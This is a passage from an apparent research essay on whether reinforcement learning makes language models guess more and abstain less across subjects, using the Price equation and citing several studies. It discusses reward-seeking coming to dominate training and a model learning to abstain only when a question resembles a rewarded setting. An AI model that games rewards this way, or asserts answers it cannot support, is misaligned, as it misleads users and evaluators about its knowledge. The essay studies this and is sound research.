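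If a training run of 10,000 answers uses a single environment, a trick that works only there can earn a reward on every answer. If the answers are split evenly among 100 environments, the same trick can earn a reward on only 100 of them, while a strategy that works everywhere can still earn one on all 10,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough.

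The implication for assertiveness is an inference, not a result from either work. Most training environments give no reward for abstaining, whether the subject is history or algebra. Guessing therefore works across environments, and more varied training should favour a general habit of guessing over one confined to a single subject.

The strength of the pressure would vary by environment. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tracks traits with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology in which the change in a trait depends on its covariance with success. If a share *a* of answers are abstentions that earn 0, and the others earn *p* on average, the covariance between abstaining and reward is

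−*a*(1 − *a*)*p*.

If a model abstains 20% of the time and is right half the time when it answers, this comes to −0.08. If it is right only 5% of the time when it answers, this comes to −0.008. It is also close to zero if the model almost never abstains. The pressure to stop abstaining should therefore come mainly from tasks on which the model sometimes abstains but guesses fairly well, such as multiple-choice tests. Obscure factual questions would contribute little, although the resulting habit could do the most damage there.

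Adding a few environments that reward abstaining could change which strategy works best. A model that always answers would lose reward in those environments, while one that judges whether abstaining will be rewarded would do well in every environment. This would fit the large effect of Shi and colleagues' 10% mixture. The risk is that a model might learn to abstain only when a question looks like one where abstaining is rewarded. Wang and colleagues' model may have learned something similar, since it recognised no unanswerable questions without an instruction to say "I don't know".

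Researchers could test this inference by training copies of one model with the same compute but in different numbers of environments, none of which rewards abstaining. If the inference is right, the copy trained in the most environments should show the largest rise in attempt rate on a subject that none of the copies were trained on.

### How far each reading survives

The habit carries over at least partly from one subject to another. Rewards for mathematics made all four of Shi and colleagues' models abstain less often on factual questions, and the final Tülu stage lowered abstention on a much wider range of questions. It is still plausible that a model learns separately how to handle missing information, false premises and forgotten facts. The opposite effects of Tülu's imitation stage support this, as does Atmakuru and Goyal's finding that rewarded models chose "None of the above" less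 often on trained questions but not consistently on others.

A change in knowledge is a poor explanation for the results on unanswerable questions, since no amount of knowledge would supply the answers. Format is more plausible, and could explain much of the fall in Shi and colleagues' experiment, where abstentions had to appear in a box. QwQ made nearly the same number of claims across six test sets, which also suggests that it learned a set answer size. Format explains Tülu's results less well, because AbstentionBench accepts an abstention in any words.

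The evidence still supports a general readiness to assert that can spread between subjects, though its strength varies with the model and the kind of question. Some of the apparent counterevidence is compatible with this. For example, o3 showed a smaller rise in attempts on SimpleQA, but o1 had left few questions there unanswered, so there was little room for an increase. Models that say less about unfamiliar subjects may be applying the same standard of confidence to every subject. The evidence is strongest for abstention on unanswerable questions. No experiment described here has trained a model on one subject and counted the claims in its long answers on another.
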